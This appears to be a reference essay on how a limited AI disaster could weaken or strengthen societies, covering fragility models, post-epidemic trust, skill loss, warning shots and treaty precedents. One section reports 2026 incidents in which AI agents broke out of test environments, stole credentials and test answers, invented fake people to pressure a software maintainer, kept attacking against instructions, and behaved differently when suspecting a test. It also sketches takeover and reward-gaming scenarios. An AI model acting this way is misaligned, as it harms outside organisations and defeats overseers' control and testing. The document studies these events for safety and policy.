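Kasirzadeh draws on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect each other, to argue that a modest shock could do great damage. A disturbance starts in one place, such as an error in a trading program, and spreads to connected parts. It grows if each failure puts more strain on the parts that still work, as when one power station's shutdown overloads the next. Past some threshold, the whole system changes abruptly. In a healthy system, most disturbances die out before that point. As damage accumulates, the system loses its ability to correct itself, and a new disturbance is more likely to add to the existing problems than to fade away.

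She considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected than any past civilization, and cites how quickly Covid disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Covid is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but the world economy was growing again the following year, which makes it poor evidence that the damage lasts. The same connections also let less damaged countries send food, vaccines and experts to the rest.

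Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly criticizes Kasirzadeh's scenario because its feedback only makes things worse and society slides toward disaster without serious opposition. He thinks real people would notice what was happening, organize and fight over it, which could slow or reverse the process. He still expects serious social conflict over AI, and notes that fear can bring about the thing feared, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure.

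Bales makes a similar case with his polycrisis model, which has more explicit assumptions. He supposes that many governments and companies continue to share power, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has limitless ambitions. In the model, AI causes several kinds of harm that do much more damage together than they would separately, mainly because they reduce society's ability to respond to problems. Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, each harm uses up resources needed for the others, rich people can protect themselves and so have little reason to act, and disinformation makes it hard to agree on what is wrong. A sudden disaster could cause at least the unrest and the loss of resources within months.

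Bales argues that a society in the middle of a polycrisis would be more vulnerable to AI takeover. Its members would be slower to recognize the danger and agree on what to do, and they might already have handed many important decisions to AI. An AI system could therefore seize control with less ability, and would have more reason to try because the attempt would be less risky. He offers this as a reply to skeptics, who often doubt that a system would be capable enough to take over or want power badly enough to try. Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to study, as NASA studies the ways a mission might fail. He mentions that a dramatic accident might instead lead to careful regulation, but deliberately leaves such helpful effects out of the model.

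Manheim's fragile-world hypothesis doesn't depend on AI at all. It holds that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, society's systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain to come. His simplest model is a system of *N* parts, all of them essential, each of which fails independently with probability *F*. The chance that the system fails is:

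1 − (1 − *F*)ᴺ

If a system needs all 100 of its parts and each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the system has a 63% chance of failing. This result depends heavily on the parts having no substitutes. If every part had a backup that failed independently at the same rate, the chance would be about 1%.

Manheim thinks modern economies are moving away from backups. Farms once needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could borrow from neighbors when something went wrong. Now many rely on satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and a failure in any of these can affect many farms at once. Companies have too little reason to pay for extra safety because a bankrupt firm doesn't bear the costs its failure imposes on others.

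The hypothesis requires that at least one critical system keeps gaining efficiency at the expense of resilience, that resources never become so abundant that backups are cheap, and that weak points stay hard to find. Collapse also requires that nobody can replace complex systems with simpler ones, that failures are rare enough for complexity to build up between them, and that one failure sets off others or many systems share a single weak point. Manheim worries that moderate spending on reliability could backfire, because rarer failures would give systems more time to grow larger and more tangled. By this reasoning, a recoverable disaster might do some good by exposing weak points early.

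### Trust after disasters

Researchers have tested the effect on trust more directly than any other link in this chain, mainly by studying epidemics. Nobody surveyed social trust at the time of the 1918 influenza pandemic, so Aassve and colleagues estimated it from the descendants of people who emigrated to the United States. They used the General Social Survey, which asks American adults whether most people can be trusted and where their ancestors came from. Children partly inherit their parents' attitudes, so the answers of people whose ancestors left Norway before 1918 give a rough idea of trust in Norway before the pandemic, and the answers of those whose ancestors left later give a rough idea of trust after it. The team compared the two periods for 18 countries to see whether trust had fallen further where influenza killed a larger share of the population.

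In the 1918 influenza pandemic, each additional death per thousand inhabitants went with a fall in trust of 1.4 percentage points. The fall was 2.2 points in countries that stayed neutral in the First World War, perhaps because their newspapers were free of wartime censorship and reported how bad the pandemic was. Before 1918, trust had followed similar trends in the countries that influenza later hit hardest and in the others.

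The study covers only eighteen countries, emigrants may have differed from the people who stayed, and the researchers could only estimate when each family migrated, by assuming 25 years per generation. They suggest that open and accurate information might limit the damage to trust, but they could not test this, and in their results trust fell most where censorship was weakest.

The evidence on trust in government is better. *The Political Scar of Epidemics* (2020), by Aksoy, Eichengreen and Saka, combined Gallup surveys of about 750,000 people in 142 countries with records of epidemics since 1970. It compared people by their exposure to epidemics between the ages of 18 and 25, when political attitudes tend to form. Those with the highest exposure were 7.2 percentage points less likely than those with none to have confidence in the honesty of elections, and 5.1 points less likely to have confidence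 in the national government. On average, about half of respondents had confidence in each. The loss lasted at least two decades, was larger under weak governments, and appeared in democracies but not in autocracies.

In the published version, Eichengreen, Saka and Aksoy (2024) found that the distrust did not extend to most other institutions. The main exception was the public health system, which people would most need in another epidemic. Using a different survey, of more than 75,000 people, Eichengreen, Aksoy and Saka found that exposure to an epidemic lowered people's trust in scientists but did not change their view of science as an endeavor.

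Koren and Weidmann (2025), in *Infectious disease outbreaks drive political mistrust*, compared similar people within the same African countries, some of whom lived within 100 kilometers of a recent outbreak of a deadly disease such as Ebola. Those near an outbreak trusted the president, parliament and ruling party about 0.2 points less on a four-point scale. Outbreaks across a border had no such effect. Trust in the army did not fall, which could matter if a government later wanted to rule by emergency powers.

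Trust does not always decline after a disaster. *Trusting Others During a Pandemic* found that trust in other people during Covid was almost exactly at its expected level, after the researchers weighted their sample to match the population. American trust in government rose after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Aassve and colleagues cite a study suggesting that effective action against Ebola increased trust in the authorities. Guido Alfani, one of those colleagues, suggests in Bocconi University's *The Social Effects of the Spanish Flu* that a strong government response could leave people more united.

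The spiral also requires distrust to make the next response worse. Liberians who distrusted their government during the Ebola epidemic were less likely to take precautions at home. *Are socio-demographic and economic characteristics good predictors of misinformation during an epidemic?* reports that they were also more likely to be misinformed. This link held when the researchers used votes cast three years before the outbreak as a sign of distrust, so the epidemic can't explain it. For Covid, *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic*, an early review, found that trust generally went with more compliance and fewer deaths. In some American counties, though, people who trusted their neighbors complied less, because the neighbors opposed the rules.

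Together, these studies suggest that a badly handled disaster would probably cause a lasting but modest loss of political trust, much smaller than the theories of collapse require. The 1918 influenza killed at least 50 million people, yet the countries that lost trust afterwards built modern health systems. No study has measured how much a five-point fall in confidence would raise the chance of an existential catastrophe.

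### Populations that became more resilient

Archaeology provides some evidence that repeated shocks can make societies stronger. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) studied 16 regions over 30,000 years. They used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period as a rough index of population, and found 154 downturns in which the index fell well below its expected growth. They measured how deep each downturn was (resistance) and how much of the loss the population had regained by its end (resilience).

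They tested climate, land use and several other explanations, but only the frequency of downturns remained in their final models. It explained 46% of the variation in resistance and 29% of the variation in resilience. Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups. The team speculates that downturns led people to learn about their land, strengthen the networks through which knowledge spread, and invest in infrastructure.

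Their measure of frequency may account for part of this result. They divided the running count of downturns in a region by the length of the current downturn, so for the same count, a shorter downturn gets a higher frequency. If short downturns also tend to be shallow, higher frequency would be correlated with shallower downturns even if nobody had learned anything from earlier ones.

The result also may not apply to an industrial world. Ancient downturns were regional, so people could often move or get help from neighbors, but a global disaster might leave no unharmed neighbors. The data track population size, which could recover even after a society lost its government, its schools or its ability to write. Repeated experience of downturns also mattered, and the first global AI disaster would have no precedent to learn from. Similarly, *Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance*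 found that tropical forests disturbed more often over thousands of years regrew faster, but it cautions that modern human disturbance is mostly very different and may have the opposite effect.

Recovery also takes time. The median downturn lasted 98 years, a long time for a civilization that has nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. At the 0.2% annual risk of collapse in Arepo's example, the chance of a collapse over 98 years would be about 18%. A society could therefore be resilient by the archaeologists' standard and still spend several generations in danger.

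The idea that small failures keep people prepared may carry over better. A hospital that occasionally loses power has a reason to maintain its generators and train staff to use them. But this is an argument for having many small AI failures before a large one, and it offers little reassurance about a society whose systems worked almost perfectly until the disaster.

### When the disaster was caused by AI

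After an AI disaster, people may have to switch off tools that they need for the recovery. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) distinguishes services that a firm could continue in reduced form without AI, perhaps by hand or with simple fixed rules, from those with no workable fallback. The firm may not know which services are which, because AI often comes inside purchased products and is missing from the firm's list of dependencies. A government that ordered a general shutdown might learn what depended on AI only when services failed.

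In *Expert Assessment* (2025), a specialist in food and water security warns that relying too heavily on any one technology reduces resilience, which depends on having a variety of crops and methods. Manheim imagines a dairy farm that loses its supply-ordering software and can't feed its cows because nobody there knows what it normally buys. Older methods may be unavailable because firms scrap old equipment and the workers who knew how to use it retire. If food shortages were bad enough, survivors might have to choose between going without food and restarting AI systems they had good reason to fear.

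Lost skills would make that choice harder. *AI Debris* (2026) uses the term "capability debris" for the shortage of skilled staff, unwritten know-how and confidence in human judgment that remains after an organization removes an AI system. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a mathematical model of how this happens. Let *H* be human capability and *D* the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, both between 0 and 1. Then capability changes over time according to:

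d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

The first term is learning, which happens at rate *α* and only on tasks people still do themselves. Learning is slow when *H* is low because people build on skills they already have, but the small constant *ε*, set at 0.01, lets them start again from nothing. The second term is forgetting, which happens at rate *β* and increases with delegation. In a second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others are delegating too.

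In their simulations, people keep more than 80% of their capability as long as AI is below 80% of expert level. When AI reaches 90%, their capability falls to about 16%. Occasional AI failures help preserve capability by forcing people to practice, as does a rule that people must do a fifth of tasks unaided. This benefit resembles the finding of Riris and colleagues, although here it follows from the assumption that practice preserves skill.

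Park and colleagues call the dependent state nearly irreversible, with a recovery time of around 1/(*αε*), or 100/*α*. That seems too pessimistic for a sudden withdrawal of AI. If *D* drops to zero and stays there, their equation gives only about 4.6/*α* to get from no capability to half, because recovery starts slowly and then speeds up. People also regularly learn medicine or engineering from scratch if they have teachers and textbooks, which the equation leaves out. The greater danger is that the last experts retire or die before training anyone, and that hospitals and power stations need experts before new ones can be trained.

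The model also goes well beyond the data. Its forgetting rate in each field is based on a single measurement, and its main test compares school mathematics scores with internet use instead of AI use. For medicine, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that directly measured a loss of skill. In that study, 19 experienced doctors in four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before the clinics adopted an AI detection tool. Three months after its introduction, the rate in colonoscopies without AI had fallen to 22.4%. The study was not randomized, so changes in the patients or the season might explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, the doctors became noticeably worse at finding these growths within a few months, and nobody knows how quickly they would improve again.

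Digital evidence could also become unreliable. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, people can no longer tell fake documents and recordings from real ones, and even a message from a relative may be fake. Bales adds that persuasive fakes do harm both by making people believe false things and by making them doubt true ones, though he notes that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on elections so far. The evidence for a general loss of trust in records is weaker than the evidence on skills.

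After an AI disaster, though, doubt would be more reasonable than usual. Recovery depends on records of property ownership, contamination and other countries' missile movements, and people might know that the AI system responsible had been able to alter those records. A government that saw signs of a new outbreak or an approaching attack would have to decide whether the data were real, and then persuade suspicious citizens and rivals. Investigators would also have to decide whether to trust the AI system's logs, which they would need to find out what went wrong before anyone built a similar system.

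## When a disaster teaches societies to prevent the next one

A disaster that leaves a society poorer and less trusting may also make it more careful. People who work on AI risk use the term "warning shot" for a limited disaster or near miss that could move people to prevent a worse one.

### The case for a warning shot

Because no AI takeover has happened, officials must judge the danger from arguments, forecasts and laboratory tests, which are easy to set aside when a restriction would cost money or slow down a national industry. A disaster would make the danger concrete and much harder to dismiss as science fiction. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, gives the example of a rogue AI system that shuts down power grids in several countries for a week before people contain it.

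A real failure would also give engineers something to study. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes what NASA learned from the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967. Engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky cooling line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen and flammable material. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. Engineers might similarly learn from an AI disaster how a system got past its controls under real conditions, which tests may not reproduce if the system can tell it is being tested.

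Finally, a disaster could make new laws possible. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that major policy change happens when three "streams" meet: a problem becomes undeniable, experts have a workable solution ready, and the politics are favorable, perhaps because the public mood has shifted or a new leader has taken office. This opens a brief "policy window", and advocates, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, have to push their proposals through before it closes. A disaster makes the problem undeniable and may also change the public mood, but experts still need to have a solution ready.

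The Option Space argues that ChatGPT opened a window of this kind in November 2022 without any disaster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Legislators then amended the European Union's draft AI Act, and several countries set up institutes to test AI for safety. But the international summit that followed at Bletchley Park in England produced only a non-binding declaration.

The benefit doesn't have to be large if the disaster is small. In the earlier example, with a 3% chance of never recovering, a disaster lowered total risk only if it made the later attempt at least 2.6 percentage points safer. If the chance of never recovering were only 0.1%, an improvement of about 0.1 points would be enough. A near miss that destroyed nothing would help if it made people even slightly more careful. But people tend to pay more attention when the damage is greater, and greater damage is more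 likely both to change policy and to weaken the institutions that would have to carry it out.

### Why Chernobyl led to treaties and Three Mile Island did not

The Option Space examines when past disasters and discoveries led to international agreements. Such agreements matter especially for AI because a country that restrained its own companies would still face the danger from companies elsewhere.

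On March 28, 1979, a cooling failure and operator mistakes caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died immediately, but about 140,000 people left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier and had already frightened many of them. The United States reformed its nuclear regulator, and the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and compare their performance. Other countries sent observers and improved their training and emergency plans, but nobody negotiated a treaty. The harm had stayed within one country, and American regulators could fix the failures themselves.

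The explosion at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986 spread fallout across Europe. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected abnormal radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden demanded an explanation. No treaty required a country to warn its neighbors. Within five months of the accident, governments had agreed to two binding conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and the other on assistance after them.

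They could act so quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had the technical experts and lawyers to draft the texts. The Soviet Union was already a member of the agency, and might have refused to attend a conference called by Western governments. For comparison, the treaty banning landmines took 14 months even with an unusually fast procedure.

After Chernobyl, nuclear operators founded a world association modeled on the American institute that Three Mile Island had prompted. Three Mile Island had produced no treaty, but it still helped shape the response to Chernobyl seven years later. Similarly, the Moscow–Washington hotline set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis preceded broader arms-control agreements.

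The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but it led only to a non-binding action plan. The Option Space attributes Chernobyl's greater effect to the combination of a clear problem, a capable institution and favorable politics. But the IAEA was just as available in 2011, and everyone knew where the radiation came from. Another likely reason is that the 1986 conventions already covered notification and assistance, so Fukushima revealed no equally obvious gap in the law.

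Most of the preparation for protecting the ozone layer came before the shock. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that industrial chemicals called CFCs were destroying the layer, and for a decade the chemical industry successfully lobbied against regulation. When scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, the United Nations Environment Programme already had a framework for negotiations. DuPont, a major manufacturer, had developed profitable substitutes and now supported controls. Even the Reagan administration, which usually opposed regulation, pushed for a strong treaty. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it has since cut the use of ozone-depleting substances by 98% from the 1990 level.

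Covid had a weaker effect. Governments revised the World Health Organization's existing rules after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and agreed no new binding treaty after the Ebola epidemic of 2014. Covid led to a binding treaty, the Pandemic Agreement of 2025, but the negotiations took more than three years. The agreement has no direct means of enforcement, the United States did not join, and governments left questions about sharing pathogens unresolved. The Option Space attributes Covid's weaker effect to geopolitical rivalry and the dispute over whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory.

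It concludes from these cases that five conditions make an agreement more likely: an institution with technical expertise and diplomatic standing, clear evidence of what caused the harm, harm that crosses borders, political incentives to cooperate, and solutions that governments can adopt quickly. The scores for the four main cases are based on its account, and the AI column is this reference's own judgment.

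| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone hole | Covid | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Depends on the disaster |
| Harm across borders | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely |
| Incentives to cooperate | No | Yes | Yes | Weak | Weak |
| Ready solutions | Domestic only | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
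| Result | No treaty | Two conventions in five months | Treaty in two years | Weak treaty after years | None yet |

The Option Space calls its findings "a rough map" and not a predictive model. It chose cases that people in AI policy already discuss and derived the conditions from those same cases, so the conditions haven't been tested independently. A treaty also doesn't necessarily prevent accidents. The Chernobyl conventions dealt with warning neighbors and helping after an accident, and neither made a reactor less likely to explode. The inspections that followed Three Mile Island may have done more to prevent accidents, though they involved no treaty.

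### How an AI disaster would score

AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. Several countries have safety institutes with technical expertise, but none of these institutes can bring rival governments together and draft a treaty that both sides would trust. After a disaster, governments would probably have to build such a body first, while also restoring power or treating the sick.

Some AI disasters would have clearer causes than others. If an AI agent attacked a company, its developer might have a complete record of what it did. If financial markets crashed, investigators would have to separate the model's behavior from the choices of the firms using it, the actions of hostile users and the interactions between many systems. An engineered pandemic would be even harder to trace. People still disagree about where Covid came from, and investigators would have to establish not only the virus's origin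 but also that AI had given essential help. Someone could hide that help by spreading questions across many accounts or using a downloadable model that no company monitors.

Cross-border harm is the condition an AI disaster would most easily meet, because companies around the world depend on the same few models, and markets and viruses cross borders. But a blackout confined to one country could, like Three Mile Island, lead to domestic reforms and draw foreign observers without producing a treaty.

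Incentives are the greatest difficulty. DuPont could support a ban on CFCs because it had something else to sell, but no AI company has a substitute for more capable AI. Governments that see AI as a source of military and economic power would also worry that rivals might cheat on an agreement, whereas giving up CFCs involved little strategic risk.

Governments could quickly agree to report serious AI incidents to one another, under an agreement modeled on the 1986 convention on notification of nuclear accidents. They could also require outside testing before a company releases a model. But they have no technical fix comparable to the CFC substitutes, because current methods for making advanced AI safe are unreliable. Limiting development might therefore be the measure most likely to prevent a worse disaster, but it is also the one that companies and governments would be most reluctant to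 accept.

### Learning the wrong lesson

Beckstead doubted that a global catastrophe would make humanity much safer in general, because people mostly learn about the hazard they have just experienced. This objection is weaker when the disaster and the largest remaining danger both come from AI. But AI disasters could be very different from one another. If a terrorist used an AI system to design a pathogen that caused a pandemic, people would learn about misuse, and they might tighten control of DNA synthesis without worrying any more about an AI system that pursues goals of its own.

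Yudkowsky and Soares think this mismatch is almost unavoidable. In their view, a superintelligence that turned against people would win, so any disaster that people survive must come from a much less capable system. After a terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus, companies might conclude that they must quickly build better AI for defense. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might argue that a smarter model would have noticed. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers would learn much from the failure itself. NASA's engineers understood every component of their spacecraft, but AI developers train their systems instead of designing each part, and they usually respond to bad behavior by retraining until it becomes rare.

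People also need to recognize the event as a warning. To show how they could miss it, some campaigners for AI regulation describe a hypothetical AI system that controls life-support machines and causes several thousand deaths across different hospitals. One hospital blames a power failure and another a faulty update. Lawyers offer explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators find the real cause, most of the public believes another explanation or has stopped paying attention.

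Near misses are even easier to dismiss, because nothing terrible happened. People can interpret the nuclear close calls of the Cold War as a sign that the world was lucky, or that the safeguards worked. Early attempts by a weak AI system to deceive people will probably look clumsy or funny, and developers can patch each one. After enough harmless incidents, a more serious one may seem routine. Safety engineers call this the normalization of deviance, and it often comes before industrial accidents.

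Even a shock as enormous as Covid may not lead societies to take an obvious precaution. Before 2020, some biosecurity experts already worried about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more infectious or deadly. Yudkowsky and Soares note a serious possibility that Covid began with a laboratory accident, and they point out that restricting the research would have burdened few people because few scientists do it. They wrote that, as of August 2025, the research continued largely unrestricted worldwide and the issue had become more political.

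They do allow for a better outcome. A minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, even if a much weaker system caused it, provided that people in government already wanted a ban. Similarly, the United States invaded Iraq after the September 11 attacks, though Iraq's government was largely unconnected to them, because some officials had wanted to remove that government for years. This fits Kingdon's theory, since officials who already wanted a ban would be policy entrepreneurs with a solution ready.

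A more hopeful reply is that these comparisons don't fit AI. Politicians could wait for a reactor accident or a pandemic before acting because they would probably survive the first one. If they came to believe that a single AI failure could kill them and everyone else, they might treat it as seriously as the threat of war, without needing a disaster to convince them. Governments recognized the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, although they then built thousands of them. This reply is a good reason not to assume that nothing can change before a disaster, but politicians would still need to be persuaded of the danger, which is what a warning shot is supposed to do.

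### The AI agents that attacked outside systems in 2026

A series of incidents in 2026 offers a small test of these ideas. On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible.

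Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing how well they could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards turned off. The test environment was supposed to let the models install software packages but not reach the internet. They found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the packages, used it to get into OpenAI's research network, and moved through the network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions to their test, and took them from its production database.

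*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The prompts had described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases after searching about 141,000 test records, and disclosed them on July 30. The fourth had happened in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August because its first search had missed some of the records.

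The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident during a hacking exercise. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it proposed malicious code for a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI staff noticed only because the agent sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

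AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had no system monitoring the runs in real time. These events happened between July 25 and 28, only days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked another company. Four days is little time to revise a procedure, but a safety institute would be among the quickest to recognize such a warning.

The investigation afterwards produced detailed knowledge. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the attack in a simulation where the models' actions could not reach the internet. Models on long tasks work from written summaries of their progress, so the researchers could edit the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even after 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although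 it acknowledged when asked directly that this would harm a real person. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would cause harm. Mythos 5 frequently justified its actions with bad reasoning. For example, it treated a file for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. Such justifications could mislead a monitor that checks a model's reasoning for bad intentions.

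This is closer to an accident investigation than Yudkowsky and Soares expected from the industry, but it didn't establish the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that safety training had carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they would have needed details of the training to check. They also couldn't be sure that later models had improved, because although the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in this experiment, that was perhaps partly because it more often reasoned that it might be taking a safety test. NASA could fly a redesigned spacecraft to see whether it worked, but AI developers can be much less certain of a fix when the model behaves well while suspecting a test.

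### What governments and companies did next

The people running the tests changed their practices quickly. OpenAI tightened controls on its research infrastructure even though this slowed its researchers, and shut down the prototype. AISI began to require a reason for giving agents internet access and to build monitoring that can stop a run in progress. Both brought in METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models.

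They didn't all draw the same conclusion about AI. OpenAI's main lesson was that safety measures must keep up with capabilities, and it urged more defenders to use its models to find weaknesses. Hugging Face had first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the attack data, so it turned to an openly available Chinese model. It advised other companies to have a capable model of their own ready, and its chief executive argued for broad access to AI. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said the agent had not gone rogue, because it had done what it was asked and had basically cheated. Each conclusion is defensible, and none implies that companies should develop AI more slowly.

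On July 23, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. They cited the Hugging Face breach, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that the draft was dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the breach. As Kingdon's theory predicts, the solution existed before the problem that gave it a chance of being adopted. But the bill probably wouldn't have required anyone to report the breach, because its duty to report dangerous events applies only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach happened during a test.

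Europe's law also predated the incidents. The AI Act's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, and in October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the breaches, including whether they had affected organizations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. But the Act exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether it covers incidents during internal testing.

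By December 6, nearly five months after Hugging Face announced the breach, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. After Chernobyl, governments agreed on two treaties in about the same time. A slower response was to be expected in 2026, because Chernobyl had spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe, while the AI agents had stolen some test answers and credentials and tried to deceive a few programmers. The clearest changes came from the organizations that had run the tests, and mostly concerned how to keep powerful models contained during testing.

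## How an AI disaster could lead to great-power conflict and a faster AI arms race

Hugging Face found out who had broken into its systems only because OpenAI came forward. After a much deadlier incident, those responsible might not come forward, and a government would have to decide, while people were still dying, whether a rival state was to blame.

Suppose that one January, an AI agent that several American power companies use to balance their networks opens thousands of circuit breakers at once. The surges destroy large transformers that take months to replace. Eighty million people lose power, some of them for weeks, and tens of thousands die from cold or lack of medical care. Engineers disconnect the agent on the second day. An American contractor had built it on a freely downloadable Chinese model, and its logs are incomplete. The agent had found an unexpected way to improve the score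 its makers used to judge it, and nobody had ordered an attack.

The United States could rebuild after this disaster, but the blackout could cause a war by mistake or prompt a deliberate strike on a rival's AI program. Even without a war, it could speed up the race for advanced AI and end cooperation on other dangers.

### An accident mistaken for an attack

An accidental war starts when one side mistakes an event for an attack. In 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, Stephen Clare describes a near miss on October 27, 1962, the day Arkhipov refused to approve the nuclear torpedo. An American U-2 spy plane was flying near the North Pole to collect data on Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights hid the stars, and the pilot strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters carrying nuclear weapons took off to protect him. He turned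 back before the fighters met. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy asking whether the flight was a provocation.

The blackout could start a war in a similar way, but several things would have to go wrong. American investigators would find a Chinese model inside the agent and suspect sabotage. Officials under pressure to respond would treat the suspicion as proof and order a cyberattack on Chinese power stations. The Chinese government, knowing it had done nothing, would see the attack as unprovoked and retaliate, and the fighting would spread to ships and aircraft around Taiwan. Each step is plausible, but the whole sequence is unlikely. For illustration, if there were a 30% chance that the United States wrongly blamed China, a 20% chance that it then retaliated, and a 10% chance that the exchange became a war, the chance of all three would be 0.6%.

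Tension between great powers makes every step more likely. Clare notes that Cold War leaders were more likely to see accidents and false alarms as hostile when relations were already bad.

The main protection is time, because a government can investigate a blackout for weeks before it responds, whereas officers who believe that missiles are on their way may have only minutes to decide. Automation could take that time away. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated systems react to one another so fast that they do great harm before people understand what is happening. He compares it to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 and worries that even a hotline could be too slow. If American cyber defenses could strike back at a suspected source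 without waiting for approval, the blackout might set off a flash war on its first day.

Clare still thinks a deliberate war is more likely than an accidental one, because leaders chose to fight most past wars. Nuclear false alarms have also become rarer as monitoring has improved. But he expects pressure to put AI into nuclear command systems, where it could behave unpredictably.

### A strike on a rival's AI program

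War destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be some agreement that both would prefer to fighting. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon gave several reasons why states might still fail to reach one. The one most relevant to AI is the commitment problem, in which a state growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later.

Imagine a leading state and a rising state that must divide something worth 100. Today the leading state has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. Fighting is therefore worth 50 to the leading state (60 − 10) and 30 to the rising state (40 − 10), so both would prefer a peaceful 60–40 split. But suppose that in five years the rising state would have an 80% chance of winning. Fighting would then be worth 70 to it, so it would have no reason to leave its rival more than 30. The leading state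 can get 50 by fighting now, but at most 30 by waiting. The rising state might sincerely promise to keep the 60–40 split forever, but nobody could enforce that promise. War can therefore follow even if neither side has misunderstood anything, unless the rising state can hand over enough in advance to make up the difference.

AI could cause a shift like this much faster than ordinary economic growth does. According to Clare, leaders might fear falling behind because advanced AI could accelerate a rival's economy, automate much of its military, or let it track and disable another country's nuclear weapons.

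A disaster could quickly change these expectations. After the blackout, the United States might restrict powerful AI at home while China continued to develop it. American leaders would then expect their country to become weaker relative to China every month, and might consider sabotaging Chinese data centers before the gap grew. Alternatively, the United States might start a crash program to build better AI for defense, and Chinese leaders might consider sabotaging American data centers for the same reason. Either country could consider sabotage without believing that the blackout was an attack.

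Brundage warns that a state could feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. Fearon, who contributed to the same volume, thinks this fear would be mistaken. He argues that no state could test a disarming first strike under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons around or find other ways to deliver them. A country with a secure nuclear arsenal would therefore still be safe from invasion by a rival with far better AI. If Fearon is right, a state has less reason to launch a preventive strike, which would also risk nuclear retaliation. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. They might find it hard to believe reassuring estimates of AI's limits just after an AI system had shut down a third of their country's power.

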